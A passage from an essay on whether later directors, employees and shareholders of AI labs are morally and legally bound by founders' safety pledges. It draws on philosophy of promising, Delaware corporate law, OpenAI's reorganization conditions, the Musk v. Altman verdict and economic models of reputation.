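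Elster had done something similar himself in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*, where he suggested that voters use periodic elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness. He later decided he had taken the analogy too seriously, partly because the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip had remarked that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster came to think that a person has a part that plans ahead and can restrain the rest, but that no group within a society has the same claim to speak for the whole.

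The leader with β = 0.6 wants the year-5 review in every year from 0 to 4 and changes their mind only when the cost is due, so holding them to the plan supports the view they hold nearly all the time. But the successor who values the benefit at 7 thinks the review is a bad idea in every year. They have no weakness to overcome and no earlier judgment to protect, so a founder who forces the review on them is just overruling them.

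A founder may still be right to do this, but needs a different justification. For example, the review might protect people outside the lab, who face the same danger no matter who runs it. A successor can reasonably dispute that justification, whereas it would be odd for Ulysses to dispute his own instructions once the ship had passed the Sirens.

The self-control justification still applies to founders who stay. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause would have restrained the same founders who dropped it in 2026, along with thousands of employees who joined in between.

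### The young Russian and his later self

Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) made the distinction between binding yourself and binding someone else less clear. Parfit thought a person's survival over time is a matter of degree, like a nation's, because it consists of connections such as memories, intentions and traits of character. These connections can weaken so much that it becomes natural to speak of an earlier self and a later one.

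Parfit's example is a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

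In middle age he does ask. Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it, but his wife may feel that she made hers to the young man she married, and that her cynical husband can't cancel it for him. Parfit finds this understandable. He compares it to promising someone who has since died that we would help their children. Nobody can release us from that promise.

He also asks whether someone who made a promise long ago is still bound by it, or whether a later self starts with "a clean slate". His view of identity makes the clean slate more plausible, though it doesn't automatically follow. You can promise to help a friend and all the friend's later selves, but if you promise that you and all *your* later selves will help, someone could plausibly reply that you can bind only your present self.

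By this reasoning, founders gain nothing by writing "we and our successors" into a pledge. But they can make a promise to people who aren't born yet, because such a promise binds only the founders.

In *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), Simon Beck argues that if a promise can't bind later selves, the young man in the example had no right to give away land that only his later self would inherit. The wife has also changed in twenty years, so her promise may have weakened as much as her husband's ideals. Beck adds that if losing his ideals is like dying, she may now be the young man's widow, which would leave the older man with no wife who could consent.

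Founders who rely on a guardian body face the same difficulty. Suppose they give a trust a veto over any change to the pledge and ask the trustees always to use it. The trustees will eventually retire too, and their replacements will not have promised the founders anything.

A new chief executive has an even stronger claim to be free of earlier promises than Parfit's middle-aged Russian, who remembers signing the document and still has something in common with his younger self. Parfit notes that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children, and a successor at a lab isn't related to the person who made the promise.

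But the lab's connections to its past needn't fade as a person's do. It has minutes, contracts and a published pledge, and most philosophical accounts treat it as the same organization after gradual turnover. The later Russian also stands to lose his own fortune, whereas a director who votes for a review is mostly spending the lab's money. Jefferson and Paine were defending people's land and freedom, but a pledge only limits what someone can do with a position they were free to turn down.

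### Five arguments that successors are bound

These arguments are meant to show that a successor who didn't make the lab's promise should still keep it, unless something outweighs it.

The most direct argument starts from the lab's own duty. Stephanie Collins argues in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members* that when a group ought to bring something about, each member ought to use their role, as appropriate, to help. Suppose a university has a duty to sell its investments in fossil fuels. The duty remains as members come and go, and a lecturer whose contract has nothing to do with investments still has some duty to press for the sale. If nobody has a role that could achieve the group's aim, members should try to get the group to create one. So if a lab has promised a review and put nobody in charge of it, its directors should appoint someone.

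The duty to keep an organization's promises comes with the position. Paine might object that founders could then bind strangers just by making their promises through an organization. But a new finance director pays the bills that the last one ran up, and we don't usually consider that unjust. A director who can't accept the duty can resign, while a person born under a constitution would have to leave the country.

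Collins also limits the duties that come with membership. The lecturer might be able to persuade a rival university to sell its investments by promising to sabotage their own university with terrible student ratings. Even if that would do enough good to be right, it wouldn't be a duty of membership, because it would betray the role. Similarly, a director's duty to support a pledge doesn't include sabotaging the lab.

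Another argument concerns the people who relied on the pledge. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon bases the duty to keep promises on the assurance they give. Roughly, if you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, and you know they want to be sure of it, you must do it unless they release you or you have a special justification. Because of a lab's pledge, a researcher may have turned down a better-paid job, and a government may have put off writing a law.

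Scanlon's account of promises as assurances fits founders better than successors, who at first haven't assured anyone of anything. But successors take over the assurance if they leave the pledge on the lab's website and mention it to recruits. Those who don't want to take it over can say so when they arrive. Scanlon also describes a weaker duty, which doesn't require a promise, to prevent losses to people we have led to rely on us. A warning or compensation can sometimes satisfy it. If a successor never repeated the pledge, other people's reliance on it may support only this weaker duty.

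Basing duties on reliance also has an awkward weakness. Labs that broke their pledges so often that nobody believed or relied on them would owe the least.

Madison's letter suggests an argument from benefits. Suppose a lab's pledge let it hire 50 researchers for $200,000 a year less than each could have earned elsewhere. Over three years the lab saved $30 million, and its current leaders still use the models those researchers built. It seems unfair for those leaders to keep these benefits without honoring the pledge.

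Robert Nozick attacked this kind of argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system, and each of them spends a day running it. You have enjoyed listening from your window, but you never asked for it, and Nozick thinks you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes. Successors at a lab differ because they seek their jobs and choose to keep using what the pledge brought in. Still, Madison's condition limits what they owe. If the review would cost $100 million in delayed sales, they aren't obliged to hold it just because they gained $30 million. And the researchers may have wanted a safer lab, which repaying their lost pay wouldn't give them.

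The philosopher Janna Thompson argues from consistency that people who expect their successors to honour their commitments should honour similar commitments made by their predecessors. Elster described the opposite attitude in 1979, writing that each generation wants to bind the next without being bound by the last. He concluded that later generations have no duty to feel bound and no right to bind anyone else.

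A director could consistently agree with Elster, make no lasting pledges and expect nothing from successors. The director could still rely on contracts, because courts enforce them whether or not pledges keep any moral force after their makers leave. But a lab that wants outsiders to trust its plans will find it hard to avoid lasting pledges. OpenAI's directors have approved new safety rules since 2018, and Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a promise of delays in circumstances that may not arise for years. If the labs mean these promises to outlast the people who made them, they should accept that earlier promises do too.

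Thompson also has a view about communities that applies less well to companies, though the argument from consistency doesn't depend on it. *Janna Thompson's "Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity"*, a university course summary from God and the Good Life, explains that Thompson thinks individuals don't exist apart from their society, which connects them to its past and future members. It is harder to say this of an engineer and a company when the engineer arrived eighteen months ago and may leave for a competitor next spring.

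The remaining argument is that successors chose to join. Madison thought that people who live under established laws without objecting have tacitly agreed to them. Citizens can complain that they never had much choice, but people who knew about a lab's pledge when they accepted a job there did have a choice.

But someone might join a lab because they want to change its pledge. Holden Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite Anthropic's policy a month after he joined full-time. He can hardly have agreed to support it forever, but joining only requires accepting that the pledge stands until the lab changes it openly and by its own rules.

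Madison pointed out that without tacit agreement, even majority rule would need everyone's consent again whenever new members arrived. This is a problem for a director who feels bound by nothing the lab settled before they joined, because that includes the rule that lets a majority of the board cancel a pledge.

### A director appointed in 2026

Suppose that in 2018 a lab pledged to let outsiders review its strongest model before release. In 2026 it appoints a director who read the pledge before accepting. Three months later, the board votes on whether to release a model without the review. The lab also has a junior engineer who has never heard of the pledge. One of its shareholders owns a few hundred shares and takes no part in running the company.

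| Argument | Director | Junior engineer | Passive shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members must help the lab do its duty | Strong | Weak, mostly a duty to raise concerns | Very weak, at most a duty to vote |
| Others relied on the pledge | Strong if the director has repeated it, otherwise a duty to give warning | None, unless they speak for the lab | None |
| They benefit from it | Moderate | Weak | Moderate, but no more than they gained |
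| They expect others to keep their commitments | Strong if they vote for new pledges | Weak | Weak |
| They chose to join, knowing of it | Strong | None | Weak, unless they read the pledge before buying |

The director has a duty, then, but it doesn't settle every vote. In the earlier example, a successor who valued the benefit of a review at 10 compared 9.5 with a cost of 10 and cancelled it. If the promise itself counts for 1 unit, the total is 10.5 and the successor should hold the review. A successor who valued the benefit at 7 would need the promise to count for at least 3.35 to reach the same conclusion. Nobody can measure the weight of a promise this precisely, but a director who gives it no weight is treating the lab as if it had never promised.

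Two of OpenAI's directors are in a similar position, since they joined eight years after it published its Charter.

The director may believe that opposing the rest of the board would be pointless because they all want to skip the review. Collins imagines a Starbucks executive named Sam who reasonably believes that colleagues won't help to secure decent wages for coffee growers. If they would in fact have helped, Sam has failed in a duty but isn't to blame. The director should probably ask the other directors before using this excuse, since asking takes little effort.

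The engineer has much less to do. Collins thinks that some members need only check that there is nothing they have to do. Collins also thinks that members with more power to steer the group will generally deserve more blame. But if a manager asks the engineer to delete records that the reviewers will need, the engineer should ask why, and object if the reason is to avoid the review.

Employees who know about a pledge may have both a duty to help keep it and a claim on the lab to honor it. If an engineer took a lower salary because the lab had promised outside reviews, the lab owes those reviews partly to that engineer.

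A passive shareholder can do almost nothing to make the lab keep the pledge, and someone who owns shares through a fund usually doesn't vote. But both may profit if the lab drops it. Suppose investors expect the reviews to reduce the value of each share from $100 to $95. Someone who buys at $95 and sells at $100 after the lab cancels the reviews has gained $5 from a broken promise. If the lab had kept its word, this shareholder would have had no complaint, because the price they paid already reflected the cost of the reviews. Passive shareholders may not have to fight for a pledge, but they have a poor case for demanding that directors break it on their behalf.

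### Who could release them?

In general, only the person who received a promise can cancel it. A majority of the board may be able to cancel what members of the lab owe one another, as Gilbert's account allows, but it can't cancel what the lab owes outsiders. The departed founders can't cancel that either, because they made the promise. If they say they no longer care about the review, that is useful evidence about what they meant, but it doesn't release anyone.

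Nobody can release a lab from a pledge to the public on everyone's behalf. Some of the people who relied on the pledge, including donors, may also have died. Jefferson thought the dead have no rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* suggests that the living may still have duties to the dead, partly because of the rights the dead had while alive.

If full release were the only way out of a public pledge, the pledge would last forever, which is hard to believe of a promise about fast-changing technology. A lab can come close to full release by asking the people most affected, such as employees who joined because of the pledge, publishing its reasons, allowing time for objections, and returning donations. Founders can also make release unnecessary, and satisfy Jefferson, by giving a pledge a clear end date, as OpenAI did when it promised computing power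 for four years.

A vague pledge still binds a lab to whatever all reasonable readings of it have in common. OpenAI's promise to give a team 20% of its computing power could have meant several schedules, but someone who relied on it could at least expect the team to exist for more than a year. Where readings differ, successors should say which one they accept before they know which would be easiest to follow.

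Vagueness also affects who is to blame. Pettit thinks a group can be at fault when none of its members is, but Collins argues that whenever a group fails in its duty, some member failed at some point, possibly years earlier. Founders who promised a review without saying who would conduct it or how the lab would pay for it may share the blame if it never happens after they leave.

Mistaken pledges are harder to judge. In 2015 OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. If publishing a particular result would help someone build a biological weapon, a director appointed in 2026 shouldn't allow it, because the danger to other people outweighs the promise. But the director should still protect as much of the promise's purpose as possible, perhaps by sharing the result with outside safety researchers under strict conditions.

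If the founders' only mistake was to underestimate a burden they could have foreseen, their successors have a weak excuse for breaking the promise. Promises are useful because people keep them even when that turns out to be hard. An argument like Anthropic's, that pausing alone would leave the least careful developers in front, is a better excuse if it is true, because keeping the promise would then defeat its purpose.

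Successors judge for themselves whether a pledge was a mistake, and they usually gain by deciding that it was. Outsiders have more reason to believe them if they announce the change well before the pledge would require them to give anything up. A successor who first calls a review pointless on the day it is due to begin deserves less trust than one who said so a year earlier, when the people relying on it could still make other plans.

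## Which promises does the law enforce against a new board or owner?

A director can have a moral duty to keep a predecessor's pledge and still face no lawsuit for breaking it. When a court enforces a company's promise, it treats the company as the one that promised, no matter who runs it now. Chief Justice John Marshall described this continuity in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), writing that in a corporation "a perpetual succession of many persons are considered as the same". The case arose after New Hampshire tried to take over the college by enlarging its board.

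A company has legal personality, which means it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. If a lab hires an outside firm in year 0 to review its model in year 5, the firm's contract is with the lab. Replacing every director or selling all the shares doesn't end the contract, because the directors and shareholders were never parties to it.

However, whether a lab's promises bind a new owner depends on the type of purchase. In a merger, the surviving company takes on both companies' debts and contracts. But a buyer that acquires only a lab's models, chips and staff usually isn't bound by the lab's promises, unless it agrees to assume them or a court decides that the new business just continues the old one. So the buyer could owe the testing firm nothing, even if the same researchers are still training the same models.

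### How firmly each kind of pledge holds

The pledges in the table are listed roughly by how well they survive a change of control, from best to worst. The table is based on American law, especially Delaware's, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations.

| Kind of pledge | Who can change it | Who can usually sue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | The company and the other party, together | The other party |
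| Charitable purpose of a non-profit | Its board, within limits that the attorney general polices | The attorney general, directors, and sometimes a donor who gave on specific terms |
| Provision in a company's certificate of incorporation | The board and a majority of the voting shares, plus anyone with a special veto | Shareholders |
| Published policy | Executives or the board | Usually nobody, unless a statute backs the policy |
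| Statement by an executive | That executive or any successor | Usually nobody, except for fraud or losses from relying on it |

A new board can't rewrite a contract alone, but it can often pay to get out of one. Suppose the year-5 review would cost the lab 10 units in all, mostly through delay, and earn the testing firm a profit of 0.3. A successor who values the review's benefit at 7, or 6.65 after discounting it by a year, would lose 3.35 by holding the review, so they will cancel it and pay the firm its 0.3. The founder might have tried to prevent this with a cancellation fee of 4, but courts generally refuse to enforce a fee that works as a penalty and isn't a reasonable estimate of the other party's loss. The payment is based on the testing firm's lost profit and doesn't account for the public's interest in the review.

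A non-profit has to use its assets for its stated purpose. Its directors may be able to amend that purpose, but they can't freely divert what donors gave for the old one. If they try, the attorney general can sue, but donors usually can't. A law professor told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor can't control whether a non-profit becomes a for-profit. Charitable purposes also tend to be broad. OpenAI's is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and it would be hard to prove that this forbids military work or requires the company to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research.

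The certificate of incorporation is the document that creates a company, and Americans often call it the charter. OpenAI's Charter of 2018 is instead a published statement of principles, so its promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival began as a policy that OpenAI's leaders could revise.

Policies have recently gained some legal force. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a new board has to follow the existing framework only until the board replaces it.

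A company can also choose which promises it exposes to these penalties. Not For Private Gain points out that in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. SB 53's penalties apply most clearly to this framework, but it is weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework, which remains in place. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stops developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and works with outsiders to test its safeguards. The newer framework does not commit the company to stopping, says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", and largely leaves out models used internally.

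An executive's statement is even harder to enforce. Sam Altman wrote in 2024 that OpenAI would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts, but this gave no outsider an obvious right to sue. Courts enforce some informal promises for people who reasonably relied on them, though a court would first have to determine what Altman had promised.

A promise is fraudulent if the person making it never meant to keep it and used it to get something. Of the six explanations for a dropped pledge, fraud covers only the absence of a real plan. A founder who honestly changes their mind hasn't committed fraud, and neither has a successor who never agreed to the pledge.

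### Can one board tie the next board's hands?

Delaware's courts don't let founders bind their successors by passing a board resolution that no later board may repeal, even if founders can bind them through contracts. The leading case is *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), which began when the software company Mentor Graphics made a hostile bid for Quickturn, a maker of systems for testing chip designs. Mentor planned to replace Quickturn's directors with its own nominees.

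Quickturn had a "poison pill", which makes a takeover ruinously expensive by letting all shareholders except the bidder buy new shares cheaply. A board can normally switch off its pill, and Mentor's nominees would have done so if elected. To stop them, Quickturn's directors added a rule that a newly elected board couldn't switch off the pill for six months if doing so would help whoever had backed its election.

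The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the rule. Section 141(a) of the state's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company unless the law itself or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Quickturn's certificate didn't limit the board's power to negotiate a sale, so the old directors couldn't take that power from the new ones, even for six months.

But nearly every contract limits later boards. If one board signs a ten-year lease, the next must pay the rent. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of Delaware's Court of Chancery had to distinguish contracts that are ordinary business from contracts that govern the company. The case concerned Moelis & Company, an investment bank that also advised Delaware's attorney general on OpenAI's reorganization. Before going public in 2014, the bank had agreed to get the consent of its founder, Ken Moelis, for 18 kinds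 of action. According to DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026), a shareholder argued that the agreement interfered with the board's management of the company.

Laster agreed. He held that the agreement's purpose was to decide who governed the company, so it wasn't an ordinary commercial deal. The company could have given Moelis most of the same powers in its certificate, but it used a private contract instead.

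Many companies had similar agreements with founders or large investors, and Delaware's legislature changed the law within months. Since August 1, 2024, section 122(18) has allowed a corporation to promise a current or prospective shareholder that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with a named person's consent. The corporation must get something in return that its board considers sufficient, and the contract can't include terms that would be illegal in the certificate of incorporation. The new section didn't apply to the Moelis lawsuit, which was already under way.

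On January 20, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision without saying whether he had been right. It based the reversal on whether the agreement was void or only voidable. A void act stays invalid however old it is, while a voidable one stands unless someone challenges it in time. O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that the court's test was whether the company had any lawful way to achieve the same result. It did, so the agreement was voidable. The shareholder could have sued from 2014 and had about three years to do so (HSF Kramer, 2026), but waited nine years, which was too late.

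Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court also did not rule on the substance of the 2024 amendment. A board still can't disable its successors just by passing a resolution, as Quickturn's directors tried to do. It can bind them through ordinary business contracts and, since 2024, through contracts that give shareholders a say in how the company is run. The certificate can limit them too. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) expects the decision on timing to make it harder to challenge founders' agreements from before 2024, so those agreements are safer than they looked after Laster's ruling.

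A founder who owns shares could therefore get a contract that requires an outside review before the lab releases its strongest model, unless, say, an independent trust agrees to waive it. But the board has to be willing to sign, and its members still owe duties to the company when they do. A later board might break the contract and leave a court to decide what that costs. The founder can also agree to cancel it, perhaps in return for money.

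### What a public benefit corporation's directors owe

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

This gives directors more freedom overall. A director who delays a model for a safety review can defend the lost revenue as part of the balance, and one who releases it early can often defend that choice too. If the directors are well informed and have no conflict of interest, their decision stands unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. They also owe no duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the stated benefit.

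Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. If the company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million will be enough. The planned listing would therefore let many more current and former employees sue, although they would still have trouble winning.

To change its stated purpose, a Delaware public benefit corporation needs only a board proposal and the approval of holders of a majority of the voting shares. Until 2020, Delaware required two thirds. A buyer who acquires most of the votes in an ordinary public benefit corporation can elect a new board and then rewrite the purpose, so the purpose clause alone offers little protection against a new owner.

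### The conditions that two states set for OpenAI

OpenAI's promises have more protection than those of an ordinary public benefit corporation because the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have opposed its reorganization in October 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". Both states obtained similar commitments, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives more detail about how long they last.

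| Condition | Does it bind future directors? |
| --- | --- |
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them | Yes, while the Foundation holds its special Class N shares, which its own board may give up |
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation | Yes, unless the Foundation approves a change in writing and gives California 21 days' notice |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | Yes, while the rule stays in the company's certificate |
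| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow | Yes, though the Foundation may change the committee's powers after notifying California |
| The committee's chair and at least one other Foundation director stay off the company's board | Yes, from October 2026 for the second director |
| The company reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | Yes, with no end date |

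The rule about safety and security is the biggest departure from Delaware's ordinary law, because it has directors consider only one thing instead of balancing several. A director who votes to release a dangerous model can't defend the decision by citing revenue. But the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI hasn't said publicly how it interprets the phrase.

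The memorandum is a contract between the Foundation and California's attorney general, so it binds the Foundation whoever sits on its board. It ends only if both parties agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles any dispute. But California elects its attorney general, and a successor with less interest in AI could agree to end the memorandum or never enforce it.

California also obtained only a right to review the most important changes, not to veto them. If the Foundation wants to let someone else take control of the company or change its mission, it must give notice, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the plan. To stop the plan, the attorney general would probably have to persuade a court that it violated the Foundation's charitable duties.

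OpenAI's Charter has even less protection. The company must publish the Charter, but it doesn't have to notify California before rewriting it, as it must before changing its mission. A future board could probably remove the promise to assist a rival and publish the revised version. Delaware also requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might or might not include changes to the Charter.

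Most of these powers depend on the Foundation's directors. They hold the veto over changes to the company's mission, and nearly all of them sit on the company's board too. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the company. The safety committee's chair later testified that the committee had formally asked for two delays. That weakens Weissman's argument, though the public doesn't know when the committee asked. Not For Private Gain notes that two of the newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

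That September, the group reviewed the conditions and found OpenAI compliant or presumably compliant with most of them. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. The group opposed the reorganization, so it isn't neutral, and it acknowledges that much of the relevant information is secret. Only the attorneys general have a clear right to demand that information.

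### What the court decided in Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit seemed likely to settle whether a departed founder can enforce an early promise. He first sued in California state court, then withdrew the case and refiled it in federal court, where it grew to 26 claims, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent only a few of these to an early trial. Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before it began, according to AI Law Wiki, so the trial didn't test whether anyone had lied about their intentions when making the promise.

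Three claims remained. Musk argued that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for, and that Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI had breached that trust. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he wanted damages paid to OpenAI's charitable arm and Altman removed from the board.

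OpenAI argued in part that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that he had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. He filed the federal case on August 5, 2024, so the claim was on time only if it arose after August 5, 2021. OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

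On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of trial and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have ignored its verdict, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Microsoft won as well.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. The court never decided whether OpenAI had made a binding promise to remain a non-profit, or whether it had broken one. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) is therefore misleading when it says the jury cleared OpenAI of breaching its charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyer called the verdict substantive, and it did end these claims, but it is no evidence that OpenAI kept any such promise.

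Musk said he would appeal. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the court to let the appeal go ahead before it dealt with the remaining claims. Musk's team was still preparing the appeal in late May, according to Swift (2026), *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. No appeals court is known to have ruled since.

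Musk's appeal looks difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. The jury's advisory role complicates the appeal slightly. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), a law professor says that an advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court, which would have to review the judge's own decision. Even if Musk wins the appeal, he will probably gain only a chance to argue about the promise itself.

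### What a departed founder can do

Musk had donated tens of millions of dollars, kept emails from OpenAI's first months and could pay for years of litigation. Few other founders could bring as strong a case, and he still lost without the court considering the promise. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (Murray and Andhov, 2026) concludes that it is hard to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern non-profits.

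A founder who hopes to enforce a pledge after leaving should get a contract that defines a breach while they still have something to bargain with, such as a donation, an invention or their vote. OpenAI changed in several steps over a decade, and a founder in that situation has to guess which step a court will treat as the breach. The court may find that nothing has been broken yet if they sue at the first step, or that they are too late if they wait for the last. A clause requiring the lab to certify every year that it has kept the pledge would help, because a missing or false certificate would be a breach with a clear date.

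Deadlines for suing can also help founders. Ken Moelis kept his veto because the shareholder who challenged it waited too long. A founder who holds a contractual right may therefore become more secure as the years pass, while one who has only a memory of what everyone agreed becomes less secure.

A founder who keeps shares also has some standing, but mainly to enforce the company's certificate and the directors' duties. Holding shares doesn't make a blog post contractually binding. A founder also couldn't easily enforce the conditions California set for OpenAI, because the memorandum applies only to its two parties.

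Without a contract, a founder's best option is probably to take their evidence to the attorney general, who can sue without having given or lost money. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring most claims over charitable assets, compared with the three that Musk had. In principle, the attorney general could bring a claim about OpenAI's 2019 for-profit company until 2029. But the attorney general has agreed not to object to the reorganization that replaced it, and a founder can't compel the office to sue.

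## Why would successors keep a promise, and can founders choose ones who will?

Most of a lab's pledges are published policies, which a new board can legally replace. Such a pledge will last only if the people who inherit it want to keep it. They may want to because keeping it benefits them, or because they believe in it and were chosen for that reason.

### A good name that each owner sells to the next

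In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990), the economist David Kreps asked why an owner who will soon leave would be honest. He imagined a company whose owners each run it for one period, buying it from the last owner and selling it to the next. Customers trust the company as long as no owner has ever cheated them. An owner who cheats makes a quick gain but then has no good reputation to sell. Selfish people who own the company only briefly can therefore be as honest as someone who expects to own it forever.

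Suppose a lab changes hands every year, and each owner is due to hold one outside review. Like the successor who values a review's benefit at 7, each owner loses 3.35 units by holding one. But as long as the lab has never skipped a review, researchers accept lower pay and customers sign bigger contracts. Together these are worth 3.55 units a year, so an owner who holds the review ends up 0.2 units ahead.

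If buyers expect to resell the name for what they paid, they will pay up to p = 0.2 + 0.95p, which gives p = 4. An owner who skips the review saves 3.35 but gives up next year's sale of the name, worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 today, so they hold the review. In general, a successor of this kind keeps a pledge when the discounted resale value of the good name exceeds the gain from breaking it. But if the good name brought in 0.15 a year instead of 0.2, it would sell for only 3, and the owner would skip the review.

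The argument is also circular, because the name is worth 4 only if each buyer expects the next one to pay for it. An owner who thinks buyers will soon stop caring about reviews has no reason to hold one now.

Few executives can sell a lab, but many own shares in one, and the share price includes the value investors place on the lab's reputation. Anthropic's co-founders each own about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, gives a closing price of $88.91 on November 20, the day the company completed its IPO. At that price, each founder would still have about $4.3 billion after the gifts, and a loss of trust that cut the share price by 1% would cost each of them about $43 million. If investors see a pledge as a burden, though, founders who own shares gain by dropping it, so Kreps's mechanism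 protects only pledges that somebody is willing to pay for.

Outsiders must also be able to tell whether an owner kept the pledge. Kreps thought companies therefore build reputations around simple principles, and sometimes stick to a principle even where it fits badly. A promise to let outsiders review every major model before release is fairly easy to check, but OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power was too vague to check easily.

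### Colleagues who leave at different times

Jacques Crémer (1986) found another reason for people with short careers to cooperate. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, members serve fixed terms that end at different times. Members about to leave have nothing to lose by shirking, but newer members work because they will later depend on people who join after them.

Suppose two executives run a lab, a junior one in their first year and a senior one in their second and last. Preparing the review takes 3 units of effort from whoever does it and brings each of them a benefit of 2. A junior who prepares it loses 1 this year. But if the next junior will prepare it only for a senior who did so as a junior, doing the work now earns a benefit of 2 next year, worth 1.9 today. The junior gains 0.9 overall and does the work. If both executives arrived and left together, neither would work in their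 final year and, knowing this, neither would have a reason to work the year before.

Founders who care about a pledge should therefore avoid replacing a whole team or board at once. Anthropic's staggered board terms would make a full board replacement harder after its founders' special vote lapses. But gradual turnover preserves whatever existing members do, so new directors could just as easily learn from them that nobody takes the pledge seriously.

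### When outsiders can't see who is in charge

In Kreps's story, everyone knows what each owner did. When the next buyer might not find out about a skipped review, the owner in our example will hold the review only if the chance of discovery is at least 88% (3.35 divided by 3.8).

When clients can't see that a firm has changed owners, a bad firm can buy a good name. *What's in a Name?* (Steven Tadelis, 1999) models such a market, in which good and bad firms buy and sell names. Names keep their value, but good firms can't be the only buyers of good names. If they were, clients would trust those names completely, and bad firms would profit by buying them too.

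Suppose outsiders think there is a one-in-ten chance that the lab has quietly passed to an owner who will skip the review. They might then pay 10% less for its reputation, or about 3.2 a year instead of 3.55. Each review costs an owner 3.35, so even an owner who would have kept the pledge no longer has a financial reason to.

In George Mailath and Larry Samuelson's model in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), competent buyers are most likely to choose an average reputation that they can improve, while incompetent buyers are more willing to buy a very good one and run it down.

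A shift of power inside a major AI lab can be hidden much more easily than the lab's sale. In the months between Ilya Sutskever's loss of influence at OpenAI and his formal departure, someone who trusted the computing pledge because of him had little way of knowing how much had changed.

### Whose reputation is it?

A successor has less to protect if outsiders trusted the founder and not the lab. Suppose the lab's name is worth 4 and half of that value leaves with the founder. The rest is worth only 1.9 to the current owner, who will skip the review.

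Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth (2018) studied a similar question about countries in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, testing whether people judge a country by its own record or by its current leader's. They ran two survey experiments, one about an abstract dispute and one about a detailed conflict between the United States and China. Countries' reputations had large effects and leaders' reputations had moderate ones. Leaders' records mattered more when respondents learned that the leader had more influence over the decision.

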